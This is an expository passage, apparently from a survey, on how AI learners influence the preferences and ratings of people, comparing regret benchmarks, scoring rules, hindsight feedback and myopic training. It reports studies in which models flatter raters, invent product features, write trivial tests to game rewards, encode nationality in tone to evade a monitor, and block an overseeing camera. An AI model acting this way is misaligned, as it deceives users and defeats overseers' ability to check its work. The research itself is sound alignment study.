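One possible benchmark between the EIRD set and the smoothed simplex is the class of patterns that a platform can sustain once it has established them. Such a pattern is realizable at the memory vector it would produce, as half gossip is in the news example. Agarwal and Brown prove that even approximating the reward of the best such pattern is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised solution, which few computer scientists expect.

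The proof builds a preference model from a known hard problem, finding the largest set of points in a network with no two linked. The person's memory shares represent a proposed set of points. Only item 1 gives a reward, and its score is proportional to the size of the proposed set, provided no two points in it are linked. Finding the memory with the highest reward then means solving the network problem. The difficulty remains even if the platform knows the preference model and the rewards never change.

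Few real people are likely to have preferences of this kind. The theorem also concerns the best available pattern, while a platform can influence people considerably with a pattern that is profitable but not the best. *Assortment Optimization Under History-Dependent Effects* (2024) reports a similar contrast for shops that plan their product ranges over several periods. The planning problem is NP-hard when history affects customers negatively, but the paper identifies a form of policy that is optimal in its addiction case.

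Short memories can make learning harder here, though they made it easier in the results on policy regret with a memory bound, where the learner could repeat an action until its earlier ones stopped mattering. A comparator in the EIRD set may need different menus in different states to produce the same choices, and if γ is below 1/2, the person's preferences can change sharply after every choice. Agarwal and Brown construct preference models in which an even split between all items is optimal and realizable everywhere, but each recent history needs its own menus to produce it. There are about n^(log n) such histories, which grows faster than any fixed power of n. The learner keeps reaching histories it hasn't seen before, so its regret stays linear over a horizon of about that length, even with fixed rewards. The learner can therefore fail to meet a benchmark that requires no influence on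 the person, because it doesn't know the person well enough.

The problem is again easier when people have short memories and like what is familiar. The 2024 paper gives an algorithm that chooses one item, keeps it on every menu for a long block, and fills the other places with the items the person remembers least. The person's choices drift towards the chosen item, and the algorithm treats the average reward as the result of trying that item. Its regret against a version of the smoothed simplex is of order T^(5/6), as long as the rewards don't change too often. So when people have short memories, an algorithm can sometimes meet the benchmark that calls for influence, and sometimes no algorithm can meet the one that doesn't.

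### A floor under the reward

A bound on regret sets a minimum for the learner's reward but no maximum. In the news example, the learner that gets an even split earns 200 points in 600 rounds and meets the EIRD benchmark. If the person's taste changes quickly, a learner that keeps gossip on every menu earns close to 300, so it also meets the benchmark, with a regret of about −100. Leaving influential patterns out of the comparator class therefore means the learner doesn't need them to meet the benchmark, but, as with flattery, it doesn't prevent the learner from using them.

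Agarwal and Brown's own algorithm can choose targets outside the EIRD set. Computing the set exactly would require checking every possible memory vector, so the algorithm excludes only the targets it has found to be unrealizable at the memory vectors where it estimated the person's scores. The remaining targets always include the EIRD set, apart from small estimation errors, but may include others. If a person's memory is already more than half gossip when they start using the site, the algorithm can aim for half gossip for as long as that memory lasts.

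In Kim and colleagues' model, the learner can choose only from the family that sets the benchmark for its selection regret, so removing an option from that family forbids it. If a learner can show any menu, a developer has to add a constraint or change the loss to forbid an option. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), for example, proposes explicit limits on how far and how fast a system may shift preferences away from a baseline.

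Even a learner that stays within the EIRD set changes the person. Suppose a site aims for an even split, and a new user has never chosen gossip. At first, the site has to put gossip on every menu. As gossip approaches a third of the person's memory, its score rises from 0.5 to 0.83 and its menu time falls from 1 to 0.75. The site has thus given this person a taste for gossip. Since the memory vector records past choices, any new pattern of choices that differs from them will alter it. The benchmark guarantees only that a learner can meet it without first causing such a change.

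The rewards in these papers belong to the platform. Agarwal and Brown mention advertising revenue, watch time and purchases. Their scores describe what people choose, which may differ from what is good for them. The rule for excluding patterns doesn't depend on what is good for the person either. If we swap the labels of gossip and science, the EIRD set excludes the pattern in which a reader gradually comes to enjoy science.

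A rating depends on the rater's state as well as on the answer, so the idea has to be adapted before it applies to ratings. The closest equivalent is the highest rating that the learner could get whatever the rater's state. In the running example with only candid and flattering answers, this is 0.6. An unflattered person gives that rating for candour, and a flattered person gives a higher one. A learner that is always candid meets this benchmark exactly. If wearying answers are also possible, the dulled state lowers the benchmark to 0.1 per round, even for a learner that never wearies anyone. The wearying learner would then meet it too. A developer could avoid this by leaving out states that a reasonable learner would never cause, but would then have to decide which states those are.

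## Which version of the person scores the comparison

External regret and policy regret evaluate an alternative against different histories, but in both, the person rates each round as they are in that round, so a flattered person rates the answers they get while flattered. The choice of who scores is separate from the choice of history. A developer could instead have one version of the person score all 100 rounds, including those in which the real person would have been in another state.

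### One scorer for every round

The table applies this idea to the three constant learners in the running example.

| Who scores all 100 rounds | Totals for candid, flattering and wearying answers | Regret if always candid | Regret if always flattering | Regret if always wearying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unflattered person | 60, 40, 10 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| The flattered person | 70, 90, 10 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
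| The dulled person | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Policy regret ranked the flattering learner above the candid one. The unflattered version of the person reverses that ranking, the flattered version keeps it, and the dulled version can't tell the two learners apart.

With a fixed scorer, each rating depends only on the current answer, as it does with an oblivious rater. External and policy regret are therefore equal, and the order of the answers doesn't affect them. The alternating learner and the one that switches to flattery halfway had different policy regrets, but with a fixed scorer they both have a regret of 10, whether that scorer is the unflattered or the flattered version of the person.

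Many of these ratings are hypothetical. If a learner always flatters, the person rating its answer in round 50 has already been flattered, so nobody can observe how they would have rated it otherwise. A developer can ask the person at the start how they would rate various later answers, but the person then has to judge those answers for their future self.

### Versions of the person that disagree

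Carroll and colleagues (2024) model this problem formally as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of world states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and one reward function that scores every step. The dynamic version adds a set of cognitive states, written θ, and gives each its own reward function. An action can change the world, the person or both. Any version of the person can score any step, including steps taken while the person was in a different cognitive state. In the running example, the world never changes, and each row of the ratings table is one reward function.

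A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it gets the highest expected total when version θ of the person scores every step. The process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every version the person could become. The running example is ambiguous because the unflattered person scores constant candour highest and the flattered person scores constant flattery highest, so no learner has zero regret under every version's scoring.

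The disagreement is sharper in the case of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Natural Bob rates each step at 10 if the system leaves him alone and at −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. Converted Bob rates being left alone at −100 and being shown conspiracy theories at 100. Over ten steps, always showing him conspiracy theories has a regret of 1,100 by natural Bob's ratings, and always leaving him alone has a regret of 2,000 by converted Bob's ratings.

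Bob's cognitive state can be treated as part of the state of the world, with a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues argue that this either lets Bob at each moment score that moment, which is only one of the possible answers, or leaves open which Bob should score. They also prove that once someone has chosen a rule for scoring whole histories, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent it, with a state that records the entire history and a reward that arrives at the end. Policy regret is just as flexible, since the last loss may depend on all the learner's answers, so its formula doesn't determine which Bob should score either.

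### Eight scoring rules

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI system might maximise. They write about optimal policies, but we can define a regret for each objective as the best available score minus the learner's score. In the table, R(θ, a) is the rating that version θ gives to answer a. The person is θ_t in round t, θ_1 at the start and θ_end after the last answer. We use constant candour as the policy of inaction, under which the person develops as they would without influence. The last column gives the regrets of the candid, flattering and wearying learners, in that order.

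| Rule | Score to maximise | Benchmark | Regrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Sum of R(θ_t, a_t) | Best policy, with each round scored by the person of that round | 29.5, 0, 79.5 |
| Final reward | Sum of R(θ_end, a_t) | Best policy, scored by the person it leaves behind | 30, 0, 80 |
| Initial reward | Sum of R(θ_1, a_t) | Best policy, scored by the person at the start | 0, 20, 50 |
| Natural-shifts reward | Sum of R(θ, a_t), averaged over the states θ likely in round t under inaction | Best policy, scored by the person as they would have developed anyway | 0, 20, 50 |
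| Constrained real-time reward | Sum of R(θ_t, a_t), using only policies that leave the person's development unchanged | Best permitted policy | 0, not permitted, not permitted |
| Myopic reward | R(θ_t, a_t), separately in each round | Best answer for the person the learner faces in that round | 0, 0.2, 0.5 |
| Privileged reward | Sum of R(θ*, a_t) for one chosen version θ* | Best policy in the eyes of θ* | 0, 20, 50 if θ* is unflattered; 20, 0, 80 if flattered |
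| ParetoUD | A separate total for every θ, none of which may fall below its total under inaction | Inaction, scored by each version in turn | Passes, fails, fails |

Scoring by real-time reward and comparing against all policies gives ordinary policy regret. This favours converting Bob, and Carroll and colleagues note that it can even favour something that every version of the person would reject. Suppose someone rates candour 0.6 and flattery 0.5, and being flattered only puts them in a generous mood that raises those ratings to 0.9 and 0.8. If either version of the person scores all 100 rounds, constant candour beats constant flattery by 10 points. But scored in real time, constant flattery gets 79.7 and constant candour gets 60, so a learner must flatter to achieve low policy regret, even though neither version prefers flattery.

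Adding the ratings of different versions assumes that a point means the same to each of them, which philosophers and economists dispute. One could reply that natural Bob should rate his conversion far below −100 if it is really that bad for him, and lower still if converted Bob will have many steps in which to give ratings of 100. Carroll and colleagues answer that converted Bob could then raise his own ratings, and the two would keep giving more extreme ratings without end.

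Final reward assumes that people judge best in retrospect. It gives a system even more reason to influence them, because their earlier objections don't count. In the running example, a learner could be candid for 99 rounds and flatter the person in the last. The flattered person would then retrospectively give each candid answer 0.7, for a total of 70.2, compared with 60 for candour throughout. Even in a one-round exchange, flattery scores 0.9 under final reward and candour scores 0.6. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to this rule, since raters judge an output after reading it. A model can then gain by flattering raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

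Natural-shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both depend on what the person would have become without the system. In the running example the person would have stayed unflattered, so natural-shifts and initial reward give the same regrets. They differ when people change by themselves, because natural-shifts reward allows for such changes. But neither natural-shifts nor constrained real-time reward gives credit for helping someone develop further than they would have alone. It can also be unclear what counts as inaction for a system that has to give some answer. Carroll and colleagues call their choice of default in one of their own examples somewhat arbitrary.

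Myopic reward ignores an answer's effect on later ratings, but the answer with the highest immediate rating may still change the person. With privileged reward, the whole difficulty is choosing θ*, the preferences used to score every answer. Carroll and colleagues include in this category Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to act on the wishes people would have if they knew more and thought faster.

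### Reward lock-in

Carroll and colleagues show that a system can gain by changing a person's later ratings even when the person at the start does all the scoring and the later ratings don't count.

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when a developer learns his preferences. The best policy under initial reward shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he returned to his natural state by chance and wanted the system to leave him alone, it would convert him again, because the policy is scored only by the preferences he had when the developer learned them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically relearning Bob's preferences may not help, since a converted Bob would still want conspiracy theories.

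The same can happen in the running example if another chatbot flatters the person just before the exchange begins. By initial reward, constant flattery then has no regret and constant candour has a regret of 20. If the developer had asked a day earlier, the figures would have been reversed.

A system can also lock people in by keeping experiences from them. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot and a person earn points together by putting onions into pots and delivering the finished soups. The person at first cares only about delivering soups, but comes to enjoy whichever task they do. A robot that maximises initial reward would stop them from ever putting an onion into a pot, even when the onion would help the team, because a person who enjoyed adding onions would do less of what the initial person values. A robot that maximises real-time reward would block the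 plates until the person started adding onions. Each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so someone who enjoys adding onions has more to enjoy.

### The reluctant poet

Initial reward can also favour changing the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He never gets started, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike it and would rate every step at −10.

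Since the initial Derek does the scoring, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. The assistant gains nothing from his dislike, which is a side effect of the life the initial Derek wanted. After 100 steps as a poet, his ratings add up to −1,000. If a step without poetry counts as zero, the assistant has a policy regret of about 1,000 compared with leaving him alone, but no regret when the initial Derek does the scoring. If the unhappy poet gave −100 per step instead, the policy regret would be ten times as large, and the regret as scored by the initial Derek would still be zero. This is why Carroll and colleagues conclude that initial reward can lead to arbitrarily bad real-time ratings.

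In another example, a man aims to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than his target. An AI system can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration. He then drinks two units, his original target, so the rating by his original standards rises from −1 to 0 a day. But he now worries about his health and misses his new target, and he rates his days at −5.

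Real-time reward handles Derek well, because his unhappiness counts against pushing him into poetry, but it fails with Bob. Initial reward and natural-shifts reward both leave natural Bob alone but fail with Derek. Final reward fails with both men. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid both failures only by doing nothing in either case. Carroll and colleagues made these judgments and accept that readers may disagree.

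### Influence that every version of the person accepts

ParetoUD gives every version of the person a veto, so it doesn't have to choose one version as the scorer. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if every version gives it at least as high an expected total as inaction. In terms of regret, no version may have positive regret against inaction. Among the policies that pass, the rule selects one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version without being worse for another.

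Always flattering fails this test against always being candid.

| Scorer | Always candid | Always flattering | Regret of flattery against candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflattered | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Flattered | 70 | 90 | −20 |
| Dulled | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The flattered person's gain can't make up for the unflattered person's loss. The unflattered scorer loses 0.2 points for each flattering answer and 0.5 for each wearying one, so occasional flattery fails too. The only policy that passes is constant candour, which is the policy of inaction.

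The result depends heavily on which policy counts as inaction. Suppose the person already uses a chatbot that always flatters, and a developer is considering making it candid. If constant flattery is the baseline, the veto blocks the change, because the flattered scorer would lose 20 points. The veto therefore protects whatever is already in place. It would also block the demanding tutor, since the unpractised pupil would object to difficult explanations.

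The rule allows influence when all versions of the person welcome it, and Carroll and colleagues designed it partly for that reason. They concede that inaction will be the only acceptable policy in many settings, and they suggest that developers in those cases consider whether to build the system at all.

### Ratings collected after simulated consequences

A rater who judges advice immediately has to guess what will come of it, and the advice itself can influence that guess. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose that before giving a rating, the rater see a language model's simulation of what the user would do after the conversation and what would result. The simulation may be inaccurate, but it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user about the likely outcome, so the assistant gains less by raising false hopes.

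Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly with chatbots that advise shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or nothing. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. Buying a product that didn't meet the requirement had a true utility of −1, and buying nothing had a utility of 0. Buying a suitable product had a utility equal to the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger language model played the shopper, simulated the consequences and compared the conversations.

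With immediate feedback, one model, Llama-2-7B, learned to please shoppers by claiming features that the products lacked. Average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average true utility fell to −0.71. When the simulated shoppers learned the outcome of their purchase before rating it, satisfaction after training was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. This method also worked with a weaker simulator, giving a utility of 0.12 when Llama-2-7B itself simulated the outcomes.

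Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, using two versions of another small model, Llama-3-8B. Participants received a requirement, chose from a few set questions and read replies the models had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy, then rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

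| Measure | Model trained on immediate feedback | Model trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Regret has its everyday meaning here, since the regret rate measures how often buyers returned the product. Participants were about equally satisfied with both models at first, so their immediate ratings barely reflected the difference in utility. The study provides good evidence about this kind of misinformation, but the purchases were imaginary, the requirements were not the participants' own, and a typical session took about five minutes.

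Hindsight can also miss an omission. Liang and colleagues report a failure case in which a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The $950 model met the requirement, so learning about the purchase alone would not have exposed the omission. By the formula, the true utility was 0.81 when it could have been 1.

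The method addresses influence on beliefs. In Liang and colleagues' model, the person's preferences stay fixed, and the AI can change only their internal state, such as what they expect to happen. Someone who learns that their new television lacks 8K resolution will usually be unhappy with it, whichever version of them does the rating. But more information does not settle a disagreement between versions of a person who know the same facts. Converted Bob could look back on a year of conspiracy theories, know everything that had happened, and still give every step 100.

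Which version of the person scores the comparison depends largely on whether the rater lives through the consequences or only reads about them. With simulated hindsight, natural Bob could read about his next year as a conspiracy theorist and judge it by his present values, whereas if he lived through that year, the converted Bob would judge it, as under final reward. But the evaluator has still had the conversation with the assistant, and if it changed their values, that change will affect the rating. Simulated hindsight therefore removes much of the reward for misleading people about outcomes, but may leave intact the reward for changing their values.

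### Choosing on behalf of future selves

People face the same problem when a decision will change their values. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Aneri, who has to choose between joining the police and working in conservation. Conservation suits her present values better. But if she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

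Pettigrew treats such a choice as a group decision by all of a person's past, present and future selves. Each self rates the whole life that an option leads to, and the option's value is a weighted average of those ratings,

U = α_1 U_1 + ... + α_n U_n,

where U_i is the rating by the self at time i and the weights α_i add up to 1. Where the outcome is uncertain, the present self's beliefs supply the probabilities.

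We can apply this to the running example by treating the person in each round as a separate self. Under constant flattery, the first self is unflattered and rates the whole exchange at 40, while the other 99 are flattered and rate it at 90. If the first self has weight α, flattery is worth

40α + 90(1 − α) = 90 − 50α.

Under constant candour, every self is unflattered and gives 60. Flattery therefore scores higher if α is below 0.6, and candour scores higher if it is above. Equal weights make α 0.01 and give flattery 89.5, the same total as in policy regret. Putting all the weight on the first self gives flattery 40, as under initial reward. For these constant policies, the scoring rules of policy regret and initial reward are both special cases of the weighted average.

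Pettigrew bases the weights on Parfit's view that many ethical questions turn on how closely connected two selves are, rather than on whether they belong to the same person. Selves are more connected if they share memories, beliefs and values, or if one has benefited from the other's sacrifices. A present self could therefore give little weight to a future one with very different values. This might favour candour over flattery, but Pettigrew gives no exact formula for the weights. The weights also don't depend directly on how the person changed. If a good education and a campaign of manipulation changed someone's values to the same degree, the connection in values would be equally weak.

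### "I'll be glad I did it"

Pettigrew rejects the common argument that a decision is justified because the person will be glad of it afterwards. He objects that this argument ignores what the person values now and rates both options by the values of the self that one option would produce. He argues that we should instead compare how each future self would rate the life it actually gets.

External regret uses the flattered person's ratings of both flattery and candour, which is the comparison Pettigrew rejects. The flattering learner does well on this measure because a flattered person prefers flattery to candour. Policy regret compares the flattered person's rating of flattery with the unflattered person's rating of candour, which is closer to what Pettigrew recommends. He does not discuss learning algorithms, so this parallel is based only on the formulas.

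One of his examples shows why the difference matters. A cafeteria offers two menus, each consisting of a pill followed by a dessert. The first pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and the dessert is lemon sorbet. The second makes you hate both, chocolate slightly less, and the dessert is chocolate. In invented numbers, sorbet and chocolate are worth 0.8 and 0.9 after the first pill, and 0.1 and 0.2 after the second.

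| Menu | Rating of the dessert you get | Rating of the other dessert after the same pill | Regret with the pill held fixed | Regret between whole menus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pill, then sorbet | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second pill, then chocolate | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

Nearly everyone would choose the first menu, which is also the choice that Pettigrew recommends and that a comparison between whole menus supports. The second menu looks better when the pill is held fixed, as in external regret.

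He also uses two terms from Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden. A choice is self-reinforcing if making it leads you to think it was best, as constant candour and constant flattery both do in the running example. It is self-frustrating if making it leads you to think it was worst. His example is Cheragh, who is considering whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would wish she hadn't, but if she didn't write it, she would wish she had. A learner is in the same position when people tire of whatever it gives them most often. According to Pettigrew, such cases need no special treatment, because a self's opinion of a life it doesn't get should not enter the calculation.

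This approach works only if different selves' ratings are on a common scale, an assumption Pettigrew defends at length. It is easy to accept for the desserts, where the alternatives are love and hatred, but harder when flattery merely makes someone more generous with every score. Higher scores could then mean that the person is better off, or only that they now use the scale differently.

### What makes a change of values legitimate

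Aneri decides for herself whether to risk changing her values. A learner that flatters its rater makes that decision for the rater, so it also matters whether the change is legitimate. A familiar test evaluates nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option, by the judgment of the people nudged. In a later paper, Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's (2019) objection that if a nudge changes people's values, they may approve of it afterwards only because it changed them. The test then has the same weakness as final reward, since converted Bob's approval would count in favour of converting him. Pettigrew looks for a replacement based on his weighted average of selves.

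Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, adds that philosophers have discussed changing preferences at length as a problem for rational choice but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy. A weighted average can show that a change is good for a person overall, but they may still have a complaint if nobody asked them.

People can also have wishes about their own values. Giang, another character in Pettigrew's 2018 book, values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. He expects this to happen if he spends more time with his friend Gail. Unlike natural Bob, Giang wants the change before it happens. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such wishes directly, because its reward functions score actions and states of the world. They suggest letting these functions also score the change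 from one reward function to another.

The weight given to such a score would matter. Suppose the unflattered person objects to becoming flattered, and we subtract 30 points from the learner's total once if that happens. Over 100 rounds, flattery earns 29.5 points more than candour, so the penalty just outweighs the gain. Over 200 rounds, flattery earns 59.5 points more, nearly twice the penalty. To protect the person in the long run, the objection would have to work as a veto, or the penalty would have to grow with the length of the exchange. Someone would still have to decide which version's wishes about the change to use, since converted Bob may endorse his conversion as firmly as natural Bob rejects it.

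## Myopic training and its relation to external regret

A developer who can't settle which version of a person should do the scoring can instead avoid rewarding the learner for changing the person. Myopic training does this by crediting each answer only with its own rating, not with the later ratings it influences. External regret, by definition, compares answers in nearly the same way.

### One comparison, two uses

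In round t, after the answers A_1, ..., A_{t−1}, myopic training favours the answer a with the lowest loss f_t(A_1, ..., A_{t−1}, a). External regret evaluates an alternative answer y by its loss f_t(A_1, ..., A_{t−1}, y). Both keep the history fixed and vary only the current answer, so neither accounts for how an answer influences the person who will rate the next one.

A learner that always gives the answer with the best immediate rating therefore can't have positive external regret. Its loss in each round is no higher than the loss of any y, so every bracket in the formula for external regret is zero or negative, and so is the sum.

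The myopic shortfall of a round is the best rating available in that round minus the rating the learner got. The total shortfall compares the learner with an alternative that may change its answer every round, while external regret compares it with one answer for the whole run. External regret is therefore never larger than the total shortfall but can be smaller, so a learner can have low external regret even when its total shortfall is high.

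| Learner's answers over 100 rounds | Total myopic shortfall | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always candid | 0 | 0 | 29.5 |
| Always flattering | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always wearying | 0.5 | 0.5 | 79.5 |
| Alternating, candid first | 19.8 | 10 | 34.6 |
| 50 candid, then 50 flattering | 0.2 | −9.6 | 15 |

The learner in the last row makes one myopic mistake, when it flatters an unflattered person in round 51. Training to minimise external regret over the whole exchange would reward that answer for its later effects, but myopic training would not. Myopic training limits which of an answer's effects are rewarded, whereas external regret measures the result of a finished run, regardless of how the learner came to act as it did.

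Exponential weights and Exp3 are myopic in this sense because they credit an answer only with its rating in the same round. Mini-batching lengthens the horizon by crediting an answer with the ratings from a whole block of rounds.

### Planning one round ahead or two

Suppose a learner knows the ratings in the running example and faces an unflattered person. If it plans only for the current round, it chooses candour, which gets 0.6 against 0.4 for flattery. If it plans for two rounds, it chooses flattery, because the first flattering answer influences the person to rate the second one higher. Two flattering answers get 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, while two candid ones get 1.2.

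Myopia removes the incentive to make someone receptive to flattery, but the one-round planner still flatters a person who is already flattered, because that person rates flattery 0.9 and candour 0.7. Myopia also removes the incentive to help a dulled person recover. A dulled person rates every answer 0.1, so a myopic learner is indifferent between the candid answer that would restore them and the wearying one that would keep them dulled.

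In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) often prefer this indifference over an active incentive to keep people as they are, because they don't want to prevent changes of mind that come from good arguments or evidence.

Earlier papers disagreed about whether a shorter horizon makes a system influence people less. Carroll and colleagues reconcile them by separating three effects of the horizon, which may oppose one another.

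The training horizon limits which kinds of influence a system can discover. If manipulating someone's preferences or teaching them a difficult concept takes N steps, a system with a horizon shorter than N can't do it during training.

The horizon also determines whether influencing the rater is worthwhile, since too few of the gains may arrive before it ends. In the earlier example of the person who needs ten flattering answers before they start to enjoy them, a planner with a horizon of 26 rounds or fewer keeps giving candid answers.

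The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a short horizon can hide the costs of influence. In the clickbait example, suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader rates an honest headline 0.6 and clickbait 0.8. After one piece of clickbait, the reader permanently loses trust and rates honest headlines 0.3 and clickbait 0.4. A one-round planner chooses clickbait every round, for a total of 40.4 over 100 rounds. A two-round planner starts with an honest headline, because an honest headline followed by clickbait is worth 1.4, while clickbait twice is worth 1.2. If it replans every round, it keeps postponing the clickbait and ends with a total of 60.

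The one-round planner has no external regret here, because clickbait gets the higher rating from both the trusting reader and the disillusioned one, but its policy regret is 19.6. The honest planner has an external regret of 20 and no policy regret. Short horizons and external regret both wrongly favor clickbait in this case because they leave out the damage to trust, as they did with the financial adviser's client.

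Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove all incentives for influence. A developer has to know which kinds of influence are possible in a particular application before deciding whether a shorter horizon will help.

### Choosing among myopic learners

Myopic training can also fail because some other part of the development process optimizes over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues studied this problem in 2020. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour, as when a recommender system changes what its users like or which people keep using it. They call an incentive to cause such a shift present if the shift would improve the algorithm's performance. Myopic training leaves the incentive present but hidden, meaning that the algorithm wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited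 capacity and experience.

One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Agent's previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent passes the test if it mostly defects, as a myopic agent should. Over T rounds, constant defection has no external regret but a policy regret of about T/2, while constant cooperation has an external regret of about T/2 but no policy regret. An agent that fails the test has therefore moved from behaviour that minimises external regret to behaviour that minimises policy regret.

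Agents trained by a standard method that ignored all future rewards almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique for tuning learning algorithms. It trains many agents in parallel and, at fixed intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of agents from the best-performing fifth. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate. The rewards were the same and each agent's training was still myopic, but agents that had cooperated were performing better when selection took place, so they were copied.

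Agents sometimes learned to cooperate even when the interval was a single round, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperation because of a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, which raises its current reward. To check this, they ran Q-learning, which estimates each action's value from experience, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

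Q-learning estimates an action's value from the rounds in which the agent took that action, and the agent had usually taken the same action in the round before. The agent therefore tends to compare cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, with defecting after defection, which earns −0.5. Policy regret is based on this comparison, so a nominally myopic method can approximate it by accident.

The same could happen with people. Suppose a developer trains many myopic chatbots, each with its own user. Because there is a tipping point between candour and flattery, some may settle on candour and others on flattery, all with low external regret. If the developer keeps the versions with the highest average rating, it will keep the flatterers, which average about 0.9 compared with 0.6 for the candid ones. A company selects in the same way when it tests several versions of a product for a month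 and releases the most popular one, whatever method it used to train them.

Krueger and colleagues propose a countermeasure called context swapping, which moves agents between copies of the environment so that the benefits of an agent's action go to whichever agent comes next. In their simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten agents and one-round intervals. Applied to chatbots, context swapping would rotate them among users, so each would meet flattered users in proportion to the share of chatbots that flatter. The earlier tipping point then applies again, and flattery wins only if more than half of the chatbots flatter. Context swapping removes a chatbot's reward for changing its own users, but it can't help once most users are flattered.

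Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service. Showing an article to a group of users raised their interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal to the service depending on whether they liked the articles at the top. Population-based training, with 20 recommenders and intervals of ten steps, predicted clicks better than ordinary training and changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. When the two methods were equally accurate, population-based training caused more change only above 60% accuracy. The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so the experiment shows that an outer loop can strengthen such influence but does not measure how strong it is in real services.

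Later researchers still hope that myopia can help, but they are more cautious about it. Carroll and colleagues, who count Krueger and colleagues among those who argue for keeping systems myopic, warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is myopic.

### Foresight supplied by an overseer

A purely myopic system can't learn to do anything whose benefits come later, unless its immediate score already reflects those benefits. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to have an overseer supply the missing foresight. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action a in state s that maximises

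immediate reward + expected rewards in all later steps,

whereas MONA maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's judgment of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what the action leads to. The system can therefore learn plans that take many steps, provided the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

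MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward for an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

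Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the main comparisons, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It could get full marks for tests that were correct but too simple. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that almost any program would pass, and then wrote poor programs. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The experiment included ten runs of each method.

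The second setting comes closer to influence on a rater, because the first step changes what the judge in the second step sees. The model summarised a loan application, with a monitor penalising any mention of the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. In all five runs with ordinary training, the model avoided the monitor by hiding the nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply reduced the ordinary model's performance but didn't affect the MONA model's. MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

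The third setting is a grid in which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the game after the first box, unless the agent blocks its view with another box and then pushes both in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. With random errors added to the overseer's judgments, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even when the errors were large, there was a horizon long enough for the task but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

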